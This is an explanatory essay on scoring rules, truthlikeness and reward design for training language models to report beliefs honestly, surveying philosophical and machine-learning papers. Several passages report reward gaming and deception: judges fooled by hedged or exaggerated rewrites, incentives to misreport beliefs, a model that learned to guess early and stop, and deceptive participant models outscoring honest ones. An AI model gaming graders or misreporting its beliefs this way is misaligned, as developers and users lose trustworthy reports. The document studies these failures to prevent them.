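Philosophers call closeness to the truth *verisimilitude* or *truthlikeness*. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie (2016) argues that no score in a broad class of proper scores can reward truthlikeness correctly.

Some hoped that ordinary scores already reward closeness indirectly. The philosopher James Joyce pointed out that Kepler was slightly wrong to think the earth's orbit was an ellipse, but that this belief led him to many true ones, more than someone who thought the orbit was a circle would have. Oddie answers that this advantage disappears if every statement counts equally. In Schoenfield's version of the argument, there are eight planets. Someone certain there are seven is right that there are at least six, but someone certain there is one is right that there are "either one or eight", and their total scores are the same.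 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace therefore suggested giving some statements more weight than others.

Oddie criticizes this whole family of scores. Each score adds up weighted penalties for individual statements. The penalty depends only on the statement's probability and whether the statement is true. It ranges from 0 for certainty in a truth to 1 for certainty in a falsehood, and it treats a statement and its negation alike.

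According to his principle, *Proximity*, if all of a report's probability is moved onto whichever possibility is closest to the truth, among those to which it already gave some probability, the new report must be at least as accurate as the old one. Oddie's main support for this is that the equivalent principle for plain statements holds in every leading theory of their truthlikeness. For example, if the truth is three, "four" is at least as close to it as "four or nine".

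Oddie's proof uses four kinds of weather, hot or not and rainy or not. Similar steps are shorter for the river gauge.

1. Under a proper score, giving a statement 50% must cost less than half of the full penalty. Someone who is 50% sure of a statement can claim certainty and expect to lose ½, so honesty has to cost less. Call the cost i. For the Brier score, i is ¼.

2. Suppose the water is medium. Compare a forecaster certain of low, another certain of high, and a third who splits evenly between them. Wherever the two confident forecasters agree about a statement, the third loses what they lose. Wherever they disagree, one of them loses 1 and the other 0, while the third gives the statement 50% and loses i. Since i is below ½, the third forecaster does better than the average of the other two, unless the statements on which they disagree carry no weight. But low and high are equally close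 to medium, so Proximity requires both confident forecasters to do at least as well as the third. Statements that separate low from high must therefore have zero weight.

3. That leaves only "medium" and its negation, "low or high". Now suppose the water is low. A forecaster certain of medium loses the full penalty, and one who splits evenly between medium and high loses only i times as much. Proximity requires the opposite, because medium is closer to low than high is.

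This version assumes that the weights are the same whatever the truth is. Oddie also considers weights that depend on the truth, with statements closer to it always weighing more. For this he needs a second principle, *Substitution*, which says that replacing one possibility with another that is closer to the truth must improve accuracy. When the water is medium, "low or medium" is closer to the truth than "low or high", so "low or medium" must have some weight. But step 2 requires it to have no weight, because it separates low from high.

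The equal-weighted Brier score shows how large the conflict can be. In Oddie's weather example, the truth is hot and rainy. A forecaster who is certain of hot and dry is wrong only about the rain, but loses 0.53. A forecaster who spreads belief evenly over the three wrong kinds of weather, including cold and dry, loses only about 0.36.

Oddie considers ways to reconcile Proximity with propriety and finds none satisfactory. Penalizing the absolute error instead of the squared error satisfies Proximity but is not proper. If penalties can be infinite, certainty in a near falsehood and certainty in a distant one will usually both receive an infinite penalty, so the score can't rank them. He leaves open whether a score that isn't a sum over statements could work, though he doubts it.

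The *spherical score*, a standard score of that last kind, suggests that Proximity is a poor test of whether a score rewards nearness. The spherical score equals the probability given to the truth, divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities. It is strictly proper and bounded. Every report that gives the truth zero probability scores zero, so moving the report's probability around can't lower its score, and Proximity holds. But the spherical score ignores nearness altogether, and so fails Substitution. The ranked score, which does reward nearness, fails Proximity.

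### Rejecting Proximity

Dunn (2018, *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*) and Schoenfield both keep propriety and reject Proximity. In Schoenfield's example, there are three planets. One person is certain there are four, while another splits their probability evenly between two and four. Both put all their probability on numbers that are off by one, so Proximity requires the certain person to be at least as accurate as the other. But the ranked score rates the certain person as less accurate, with a loss of 1 compared with 0.5.

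Dunn thinks this is the right verdict, because the certain person has overcommitted to one falsehood. Accuracy involves giving falsehoods little probability as well as giving the truth a lot, and the person who splits gives each falsehood less. He compares the certain person to someone who fully believes a false claim, and the person who splits to someone who suspends judgement among several claims. Schoenfield adds a practical reason. If you may have to bet on a false statement at odds that could be anything, your expected loss is half the square of the probability you give it. The expected loss is therefore ½ if you are certain of one falsehood, and ⅛ + ⅛ = ¼ if you give 50% to each of two.

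The dispute is about whether spreading belief over falsehoods can be a merit in itself. Oddie's principle rules this out, but the proper scores he considers all reward it. Whatever the right philosophical account of accuracy is, a developer who wants honest reports has a reason to side with Dunn and Schoenfield, because rewarding spread stops a forecaster from gaining by feigning certainty.

Dunn defends a class of scores instead of a single formula:

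S = Σ λ(X) · s(X), summed over statements X,

where s is any strictly proper penalty for a single statement and the weight λ(X) reflects how much the people using the forecast care about X. One of his cases shows what the weights add. Suppose tomorrow will be rainy, windy and cold. A forecaster gives 80% to "dry, windy and cold", 19% to "rainy, calm and warm", and 0.3% to the exact truth. She then learns that it will rain and updates correctly. Her probability for the exact truth rises from 0.3% to 1.6%, so a logarithmic score based on that probability improves. But her probabilities of wind and of cold each fall from 81% to 3%. A score that puts most of its weight on rain, wind and cold counts this as a loss, because she has given up a nearly correct forecast for a mostly wrong one.

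### What Schoenfield's scores guarantee

Schoenfield replaces Proximity with weaker principles and shows that proper scores can satisfy them. When the possible answers are numbers, she gives equal weight to every statement of the form "there are at most m" and no weight to any other statement. With squared penalties, this weighting gives the ranked probability score.

It meets this condition. Suppose two reports differ only in that the probabilities of two numbers are swapped, and both numbers are on the same side of the truth. Then the report that gives the larger probability to the number nearer the truth is more accurate.

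The restriction to one side matters. Suppose there are three planets and a forecaster gives a 90% probability to there being one. The remaining 10% can go on two planets, one away from the truth, or on five, two away. The ranked score gives a penalty of 1.81 for two planets and 1.64 for five, so the more distant number gets the better score. Moving the 10% from two to five raises the average distance to the truth by 0.1 but raises the credit for spread by 0.27.

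Schoenfield therefore controls for spread. Suppose two reports give the truth the same probability, and the first is at least as even across the false statements that carry weight. Then the first is more accurate if its probability lies closer to the truth. The average distance meets a stronger principle that drops the evenness condition, but it rewards dishonesty, as the planet table showed. No weighted Brier score meets the stronger principle, and Schoenfield is not optimistic that any proper score does.

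The choice of statements also needs care, because weighting every unbroken range equally, such as "between five and eight planets", can fail to reward nearness. Suppose the number is between one and four, and the truth is one. Someone certain of three and someone certain of four are then wrong about six ranges each, so they tie. This happens because four is at the edge, where fewer ranges include it. Schoenfield notes that the right measure of distance also depends on the use, since a host counting chairs cares whether at most fifteen guests will come, while a host planning a game for pairs cares whether the number is even.

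If too few statements carry weight, the score may be proper without being strictly proper. Suppose a weather score counts only "hot" and "rainy". A forecaster is sure that heat and rain come together, and believes "hot and rainy" and "cold and dry" each have a 50% chance. Reporting 25% for all four combinations would get the same score as reporting this belief, because both reports give heat 50% and rain 50%. Putting a small weight on every statement removes the problem.

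### McCutcheon's score for any set of possibilities

Schoenfield's proofs cover distances based on counting disagreements or on differences in a number. She left open whether a suitable proper score exists for every set of possibilities. McCutcheon (2020), in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, proved that one exists for every finite set, with any distances that are symmetric and positive between different possibilities.

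His score is a weighted sum of penalties, one for each pair of possibilities. To compute each penalty, the score treats the pair as a single answer and takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the report then gives to the correct answer. Closer pairs get more weight, for instance 1/(1 + distance), so probability on a close neighbour of the truth gets substantial credit. Each penalty is a proper score, and a sum of proper scores with positive weights is also proper. With three or more possibilities, the total is strictly proper.

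If the true water level at the river gauge is low and adjacent levels are one unit apart, the weights are ½ for merging low with medium, ⅓ for merging low with high, and ½ for merging medium with high.

| Report (low, medium, high) | Low merged with medium | Low merged with high | Medium merged with high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

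McCutcheon proves a property he calls *Proxvexity*. Suppose a report gives 10% to the truth, 30% to a near possibility and 60% to a distant one. Moving probability from the distant possibility to the near one must improve the score, up to the point where the two have swapped, with 60% on the near one and 30% on the distant one. Unlike Schoenfield's condition for numbers, Proxvexity applies even if the two possibilities are on opposite sides of the truth. It does not cover moves past the swap, which Oddie's Proximity requires when it moves all the probability onto one possibility.

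The guarantee also holds only if the report gives the truth some probability. Otherwise the penalty is infinite, so certainty in a near falsehood scores the same as certainty in a distant one. Oddie had already objected to unbounded scores for this reason. McCutcheon asks whether a bounded score could have the same property for every set of possibilities, but leaves the question open. The answer matters for training because an infinite penalty is unusable and a large one can outweigh everything else.

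### Continuous quantities and general similarities

For a quantity on a continuous scale, the *continuous ranked probability score* replaces the sum with an integral of the Brier penalties for "at most x" over every threshold x. The formula with distance and spread still holds. If the report puts all its probability on one value, the spread is zero and the score is the absolute error.

The *energy score* uses the same formula for points in several dimensions, with each distance raised to a power β. It is strictly proper if β is between 0 and 2 and the average distances are finite. At β = 2, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the report's mean and the truth, so an honest report still has the best expected score, but so does any other report with the same mean.

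*Kernel scores* replace distance with a similarity s(x, y), which can be the partial credit from earlier sections as long as it is symmetric. The reward for a report is

R = (average similarity of a draw from the report to the truth) − ½ × (average similarity of two independent draws from the report).

Write p for the reported probabilities and q for the believed ones. The expected reward of reporting p falls short of the expected reward of reporting q by exactly

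½ Σ (q(x) − p(x)) (q(z) − p(z)) s(x, z), summed over all pairs x and z.

The score is proper if this sum is never negative, and strictly proper if it is positive whenever p and q differ.

The bridge question's grader passes this test for the three possible years. If the model's beliefs are 40%, 30% and 30%, reporting them scores 0.275 on average, while reporting certainty in 1900 scores 0.15 and reporting certainty in 1890 scores 0.05. The model's true beliefs are therefore the best distribution to report, even though the same table of partial credits made 1900 the best single answer.

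Some similarity measures still reward misreporting. Suppose three explanations of the minister's resignation are equally likely and have a similarity of 0.4 to one another, while a vague sentence has a similarity of 0.9 to each. The honest distribution scores 0.30, but putting all the probability on the vague sentence scores 0.40. An inner product of embeddings can't produce this combination of similarities, and it always gives a proper score. The score may not be strictly proper, because distributions with the same average embedding score the same. With 768-dimensional embeddings, any set of more than 769 texts allows different distributions with the same average.

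### Language models that report several probabilities

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* trained a model to list several answers and also tested a version that states a confidence for each. The reward for that version adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts the average Brier penalty over the K answers listed. When a question has only one correct answer, a separate reward for correct formatting drops to zero if the confidences add up to more than 100%. If the model honestly reports its probability p for an answer, that answer adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward, an amount that rises with p. The model therefore does best by listing the K answers it considers most probable and reporting its actual probability for each. The reward treats each answer as either right or wrong, so a nearly correct answer gets no credit.

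On medical diagnosis, the calibration error for the first answer was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to list answers without a confidence reward. On HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, it was 0.31, worse than the 0.13 of a model trained with RLCR to give a single answer. The three-answer model tended to report confidences that added up to 100%, although its answers included the right one on fewer than 30% of questions. Lower confidences would have received a higher reward, but the model did not learn to report them.

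Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a score for multiple-choice tests that include an "I don't know" option. The Distributional Correctness Score is, in its default form,

(probability of the right answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know").

Two models may both assign 40% probability to the right answer. One that puts nearly all the rest on wrong answers scores −0.19, while one that puts 39% on "I don't know" scores +0.12. A Brier score computed only from the right answer's probability would be the same for both. Burns tested six models on twelve benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model's average score was negative. The best average was 0.19, for a Llama model that answered 67.8% of the same questions correctly.

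The score is not proper, and Burns says this is deliberate. Suppose a model believes that one of two answers has a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%. Reporting those probabilities scores 0.16 on average, while claiming certainty in the likelier answer scores 0.40. In general, a model does best by claiming certainty when its top answer has a probability above one half, and by giving a full "I don't know" when it is below. The score also treats all wrong answers alike, however close they are to the right one.

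A proper score doesn't require the answer to a question to be random. Burns argues that it is meaningless to ask a model how often each option is correct, because factual questions have fixed answers, but the probabilities being scored express how sure the model is. A reader can check the model's calibration across many questions.

Free-text answers are harder to list than multiple-choice options. Damani and colleagues note that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical for a model that reasons at length before answering, which is one reason RLCR uses a single answer and a single confidence. A short list of answers with confidences leaves the remaining probability unassigned, so a grader can't tell whether it belongs to answers near the truth or far from it.

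Kernel scores need only samples, not a full list of probabilities. A developer could draw several answers to one question and reward each by its similarity to the reference minus its average similarity to the other samples. On average, this pushes the model's output frequencies towards its belief, provided the similarity measure passes the test above. By contrast, the consensus training of Ichihara and colleagues rewards similarity to the other samples. With the kernel-score reward, the report is the distribution of sampled answers, but a user who asks once sees only one answer, which may be one to which the model assigns low probability.

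## Scoring written answers for the information they carry

Text can express a distribution of belief, as in "probably appendicitis, possibly a kidney stone". A grader that can work out which belief a text expresses can apply a proper scoring rule to that belief. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) proposed using a language model for this, and *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea. Both papers study peer grading, where students review each other's homework and the instructor's review serves as the reference.

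### Turning a review into scored beliefs

ElicitationGPT has four steps.

1. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of one assignment as a list of points at issue, such as whether a proof has a gap.
2. It reads whether the instructor's review of each submission agrees with each point. The share that agree is the point's base rate.
3. It reads whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or takes no position.
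4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's positions with the instructor's. If the student takes no position, the rule treats this as reporting the base rate.

Suppose the instructor finds a gap in 25% of the proofs. Wu and Hartline tested a *V-shaped* rule, which gives these scores:

| Student's review | Score if there is a gap | Score if there is no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Says there is a gap | 1 | 0.33 |
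| Says there is no gap | 0 | 0.67 |
| Takes no position | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who knows only the base rate averages 0.5 whatever she writes, so she can't gain by guessing. One who knows whether there is a gap scores highest by saying what she knows. A rubric without deductions would reward both students for mentioning every possible fault.

Wu and Hartline's theorem, as Lu and colleagues restate it, guarantees that truthful reviewing is optimal if the language model reads the instructor correctly and misreads a student's position on any given point less than half the time. The guarantee holds even if the model chooses poor points in the first step, because the rule still scores those points properly. Under a second theorem, a student with no information can't expect to score higher than they would by answering "I don't know", however often the model misreads students.

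The method also assumes that a student either knows the answer to a point or believes only the base rate. This fitted the students' reviews, which took firm positions or none, but a language model often has beliefs in between. A model that gives the gap a 30% chance scores 0.53 on average if it asserts the gap and 0.50 if it takes no position, so it does best by asserting something it thinks is probably false. With the Brier score, asserting the gap would be best only if the model gave it more than a 62.5% chance, and denying it only if the model gave it less than a 12.5% chance.

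The Brier score is more sensitive to misreading than the V-shaped rule. Suppose a model knows there is no gap, but the grader misreads its "no gap" as "gap" one time in ten. Under the Brier score, the model averages 0.90 by stating what it knows and 0.94 by keeping silent, so the theorem's condition isn't enough for every proper rule. Under the V-shaped rule, it averages 0.63 by speaking and 0.50 by keeping silent. If the grader read probabilities from words such as "likely", which Lu and colleagues mention as a possibility, the model could express its 30% belief, but the grader would also have more to misread.

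A proper rule's scores may not match human grades, so Lu and colleagues fitted the rule to the instructor's scores of the students' reviews. For each point, the rule has six adjustable numbers, one for each combination of the three positions a student can take and the two possible truths. They chose the numbers that brought its scores closest to the instructor's while keeping it proper.

On 516 reviews from two algorithms courses, the fitted rule's scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructor's. Averaging V-shaped scores gave 0.29, and asking a language model to grade the reviews directly gave 0.55. The comparison favours the fitted rule because only it used the instructor's scores. Each assignment's points were also fitted separately, to only about 23 reviews.

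### Information shared with a reference

ElicitationGPT needs many references about the same assignment to find the points and their base rates. Another approach uses *mutual information* to measure how much an answer reveals about its reference, without listing the points in advance. Mutual information compares how often answers and references occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated.

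Suppose a model answers a large set of questions about why ministers resigned. The reference answer is illness for half the questions and a scandal for the other half, and the model's answer matches the reference on 80% of them.

| | Reference: illness | Reference: scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Answer: illness | 40% | 10% |
| Answer: scandal | 10% | 40% |

If the answers were unrelated to the references, each cell would contain 25%. One version of mutual information, based on *total variation*, is half the sum of the differences:

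I = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)| = ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.30,

where x is the answer and y the reference. Shannon's better-known version averages the logarithm of P(x, y)/(P(x)P(y)) and gives about 0.28 bits. A model that always wrote "difficult circumstances" would score zero on both.

Rewriting an answer without new knowledge can't raise either number, a result known as the *data-processing inequality*. Anyone with the original answer could do the same rewriting, so the new version can't carry more information about the reference. Suppose the model replaces a random half of its answers with the vague sentence. The vague sentence then appears equally often with each reference, so it contributes nothing, and the total-variation measure falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Rewriting moves the differences in the table from one row to another. Differences of opposite sign cancel if they land in the same row, and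 none can grow.

The inequality covers only changes made using the answer alone. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, note that it doesn't cover a summariser that includes as much detail from the source as possible, whether or not it is useful. The extra detail could raise the measured overlap while making the summary worse.

### A consistent lie carries the same information

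Suppose the model writes "illness" whenever it believes there was a scandal, and "scandal" whenever it believes the minister was ill. This swaps the rows of the table but leaves the mutual information at 0.30, because a reader who knew about the swap could decode every answer. Mutual information therefore rewards a report that preserves the information in the model's beliefs, whether or not the report is true.

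The same problem arises when rewarding language-model judges. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wanted several judges to say whether answers are correct, with no known correct verdicts to check them against. Rewarding judges for agreeing could lead them all to endorse the same falsehood. Chen and colleagues instead split the tasks into two halves, count how often each pair of judges gives each combination of verdicts in each half, and base the rewards on the product of the two resulting tables' determinants.

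Suppose that in each half, two judges both say "correct" four times, both say "incorrect" four times, and disagree once in each direction. Each determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, so the payment, which is their product, is 225. If both judges always said "correct", the determinants and the payment would be zero. But if one judge reversed all its verdicts, both determinants would be −15 and the payment would still be 225, so the payment alone doesn't rule out a complete reversal. Chen and colleagues rule it out by keeping each judge's policy close to a truthful starting point.

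### Estimating the information in a single answer

Nobody can tabulate every possible text, so practical metrics rely on a language model's estimates. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compare several of them. One metric, GEM, has a language model predict the reference y with and without seeing the answer x:

score = log P(y | x) − log P(y).

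The second term doesn't depend on the answer, so it can't affect which answer is best. The first term is a logarithmic score for the belief that a reader forms after seeing the answer, so the best text brings the reader's belief closest to the model's own. For example, a model might give a scandal 40%, illness 35% and a quarrel 25%. If "It was a scandal" leads the reader to assign 90%, 5% and 5%, the first term averages −1.84. If the model states its three probabilities and the reader adopts them, the term averages −1.08. This incentive favours honesty, but it depends on the reader, a language model, drawing the right conclusions from the text.

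Robertson and Koyejo's metric, TVD-MI, needs only yes-or-no judgements from a language model. The model judges whether the answer and the true reference come from the same source, then whether the answer and an unrelated reference do. The score is the first judgement minus the second, so generic text that seems to match both references scores zero.

Xu and colleagues introduce a finer version that breaks each reference into claims. The score is the share of the true reference's claims that the answer supports, minus the share it supports in unrelated references. An answer that supports six of ten claims in the true reference and one of ten in an unrelated one scores 0.5.

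This contrast can create a new reason to misreport. Suppose each reference contains one claim, the cause of a resignation, and the unrelated references describe other resignations, 60% due to scandals, 20% to illness and 20% to quarrels. For the same model, naming the scandal scores 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 on average, while naming illness scores 0.35 − 0.20 = +0.15. The model therefore scores higher by naming illness, which is more likely than usual in this case, even though it gives scandal the highest probability. Using unrelated references on other topics would remove the penalty for naming a common cause, but then "The minister resigned" would earn credit for identifying the topic.

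### Tests with degraded and manipulated texts

Xu and colleagues tested the metrics on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They first degraded texts, for instance by deleting every other sentence, reversing a review's verdict or substituting a text about something else. A metric failed this test if its average score did not fall significantly. They also manipulated texts by rephrasing them, adding empty filler, exaggerating claims or making claims noncommittal, and a metric failed if these changes raised its score significantly. Four of the datasets had human ratings for comparison.

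| Metric | Correlation with human ratings | Failed degradation tests (of 37) | Failed manipulation tests (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Claim-by-claim version | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Four language-model judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |

The judges agreed best with people but were the easiest to manipulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge but none when it checked claims for the claim-by-claim metric, so the difference came from the task Xu and colleagues gave it.

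The noncommittal rewrites changed statements such as "the method is effective" into "the method may have some merit". All four judges scored these versions higher on all five datasets where Xu and colleagues tried them. Exaggerated versions also scored higher in 19 of the 20 comparisons, and plain rephrasings in 17, so the results don't prove that the judges prefer hedging. A language model wrote all these versions, and the judges may have been rewarding its polish. Either way, a model trained on such a judge could raise its score without any gain in knowledge.

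Noncommittal wording never improved scores on the claim-by-claim metric, but it lowered the average by only 0 to 0.19 standard deviations. A model trained on this metric would therefore lose little by presenting everything it knows as merely possible.

BLEU and BERTScore correlated weakly or inconsistently with human ratings, with correlations from −0.33 to 0.26. Each score also rose after some harmful changes. Reversing the verdicts of student reviews in one dataset raised BLEU by 0.63 standard deviations. Compressing reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR to about a tenth of their length raised BERTScore by 1.33 standard deviations, although BLEU fell sharply.

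TVD-MI's perfect record on manipulation is less impressive given its 15 failures on degradation, because a metric that responds to few changes will seldom reward a manipulation. It missed reversed verdicts in two of the three peer-review datasets. A review whose verdict is changed from accept to reject is still recognisably about the same paper, so checking whether two reviews share a source doesn't penalise the reversal.

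An estimated score can also rise when the true information doesn't. Robertson and Koyejo found that changing the case of letters at regular intervals, which adds no information, raised TVD-MI scores by 0.07 on a set of summaries. The metric's ability to distinguish pairs of faithful summaries from pairs that include an unfaithful one fell from 0.77 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

Xu and colleagues prove that if the estimate is always within ε of the true mutual information, no rewriting can raise the expected score by more than 2ε. The estimate must stay within ε for every rewrite a model might try. Reinforcement learning tends to find texts that the grader scores too highly, so errors measured on ordinary texts could greatly understate ε. Xu and colleagues tested a fixed list of manipulations and recommend adding tests in which an adversary searches for new ones.

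### Training models by peer prediction

A developer who has no reference answers can score each answer by comparing it with answers from other models, a method called *peer prediction*. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied it to written reviews. On ICLR papers, their scores distinguished human reviews from those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on average.

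Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to train a model. Several *participant* models answer each question, and a separate language model, the *expert*, predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert sees earns

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

This is GEM's formula with another model's answer as the reference.

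Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same probabilities for what everyone's answers will be. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant expects to gain by being the only one to lie, and no other equilibrium gives higher expected scores. However, if all participants relabelled their answers consistently and the experts knew the code, everyone would expect the same score as under honesty. The theorem also assumes that each participant has a single personal answer to report or distort, so it doesn't cover how a model should choose an answer when its belief is spread over several.

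A second theorem allows the models to have different probabilities, provided there are enough participants and experts. With a set A of possible answers, each group must number at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, L₀ limits how far the models' probabilities can differ, ε is the most a liar can gain, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, a question with four options needs about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the number is about 1.6 million. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its results have to stand on their own.

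Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair having a high peer-prediction score and the other a low score. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the preferences of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

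The scores are less reliable for single answers, and a larger expert can make them worse. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer worsens its prediction more. They recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers.

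The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

A model's score also depends on the other models in its group. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, when at least two of the four models in a group were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones. Deception was less effective against a much smaller expert, and the method still worked in some tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Widely shared misconceptions could have a similar effect without any deception, because repeating a common error may help the expert predict the other answers.

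## Keeping the training benefit of partial credit without changing the best answer

Developers who have reference answers could avoid most of these problems by rewarding only exact matches. They often give partial credit anyway, because a model learns little from all-or-nothing rewards when almost all of its attempts fail.

Rewarding only complete solutions makes learning harder as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 independent parts and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty by the signal-to-noise ratio of the updates, which is the size of the average update relative to its random variation. When only complete solutions earn a reward and each of n parts succeeds with probability p, the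 ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2). Going from 10 parts to 20 with p at one half divides it by 32, so a developer needs about a thousand times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal. If the model instead earns the share of parts it got right, the ratio shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

### When half credit stalls training

Partial credit can also slow learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed both instructions about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. When one instruction was noticeably easier, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward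 could lead it to learn both.

Half credit doesn't change the best output here, because following both instructions earns the most under either reward. The problem comes from how training shifts probability between outputs. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push on each output equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the model's current average reward.

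Suppose a model writes a text that follows both instructions 1% of the time, a text that follows only the easy one 40% of the time, and many different texts that follow neither the rest of the time. With half credit, its average reward is 0.21. The push on the fully correct text is 0.01 × 0.79, or about 0.008, and the push on the half-correct text is 0.40 × 0.29, or about 0.116. The half-correct text gains so much faster that the fully correct one becomes rarer at first. Without half credit, the average reward is 0.01, so the push on the half-correct text is negative and the fully correct text becomes more common from the start.

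Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the fully correct output starts out rare enough. Once a model almost always gives the half-correct output, the updates become tiny. A developer who starts with partial credit and plans to switch to exact match later could therefore switch too late.

The theorem treats the outputs as unrelated, but if a model represents the half-correct and fully correct outputs similarly, making one more likely can make the other more likely too. In some experiments, one instruction was much easier and the model still learned both quickly with half credit, even when it failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. So the choice of reward depends on how often the model already succeeds and what it learns from its partial successes.

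Stalling could also leave a model hedging when another answer has a higher expected score. If the vague sentence about the minister has a similarity of 0.6 to each possible reference, its expected score is 0.6, while naming the scandal has an expected score of 0.64. But a model that starts out writing mostly the vague sentence, along with some much worse ones, might stay with the vague sentence for a long time. So a trained model's hedging doesn't prove that hedging maximizes its expected score.

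### Credit for steps towards an answer

Fu and colleagues reward progress through a solution with a method called Progressive Point Matching. It lists the intermediate results in a reference solution, followed by the final answer. It then divides each attempt into segments and rewards each segment for the listed results it adds. Suppose the list has three lemmas and the answer. If an attempt proves two lemmas in its first segment, nothing in its second and the third lemma in its last, the segments receive rewards of 2, 0 and 1.

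A simple count would penalise original solutions. An attempt that reached the right answer by another route would earn 1 point, while a failed attempt that proved all three lemmas would earn 3. Fu and colleagues therefore count a result as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. Every listed result leads to the answer, so any attempt that reaches the answer earns all 4 points.

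They prove that this preserves the best strategies if some strategy is certain to reach the answer. Each segment's reward is the difference between two successive counts, so the rewards add up to the final count. That count reaches its maximum only if the attempt reaches the answer. The best strategies are therefore exactly those that are certain to reach it, and these are also the best strategies when only the answer earns a reward.

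The equivalence can fail if no strategy is certain to succeed. For example, a strategy that always proves the three lemmas but never reaches the answer averages 3 points, while one that reaches the answer 70% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 2.8. The first scores higher, although only the second ever solves the problem. A model also has no strategy that is certain to succeed when it faces a factual question it can neither look up nor work out.

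An older technique, *potential-based shaping*, takes back the progress credit when an attempt fails. Each attempt's total then equals its all-or-nothing reward, so the best strategy stays the same. But the updates also point in the same direction on average as all-or-nothing updates, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing from them. Fu and colleagues let failed attempts keep their credit, which gives the model something to learn from, but the best strategy is then guaranteed to stay the same only under certain conditions.

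Another advantage of credit for steps over credit for a nearly correct answer is that the model's best final answer is still the one it considers most probable given its work so far. Suppose an attempt has earned 3 of 4 points and only the final answer remains. The right answer adds 1 point and every wrong answer adds nothing, however close it is, just as under exact-match reward.

Grading each part of a task separately by exact match also makes the most probable answer to each part the best one. Together, those answers may not form the most probable combination, as in the "send four boats" example. This is harmless if the parts are separate questions, but it is a problem if the reader needs one consistent account.

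Progressive Point Matching gives less protection against misreporting in the intermediate steps. It deducts nothing for a false claim there, so a model can gain by stating a lemma it doubts. This need not mislead anyone in rough work, where a reader expects false starts, but in a finished solution it creates the same incentive as a rubric that only rewards mentions.

Fu and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic word problems of increasing length, using Gemini to judge which results each attempt had reached. The table shows the share of problems solved after equal amounts of training.

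| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Correct answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Points, paid as one total | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, paid by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding the model by segment helped most on the longer problems, which the model seldom finished. The gains on ordinary mathematics were less consistent. Compared with training on correct answers only, the method raised accuracy from 44.1% to 45.9% on held-out problems and from 35.4% to 37.9% on the HMMT competition, but lowered it from 56.0% to 53.5% on the AIME competition. On a set of problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, the method beat the best alternative, which gives the model part of a reference solution to start from.

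In that last experiment, a model trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens (word fragments) did better than one trained with 8,000 when both were tested with a limit of 16,000. The model trained with 8,000 had learned to guess an answer early and stop, which Fu and colleagues suggest was a way to finish within the limit. The model trained with 4,000 never finished during training, so all its reward came from intermediate results.

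### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

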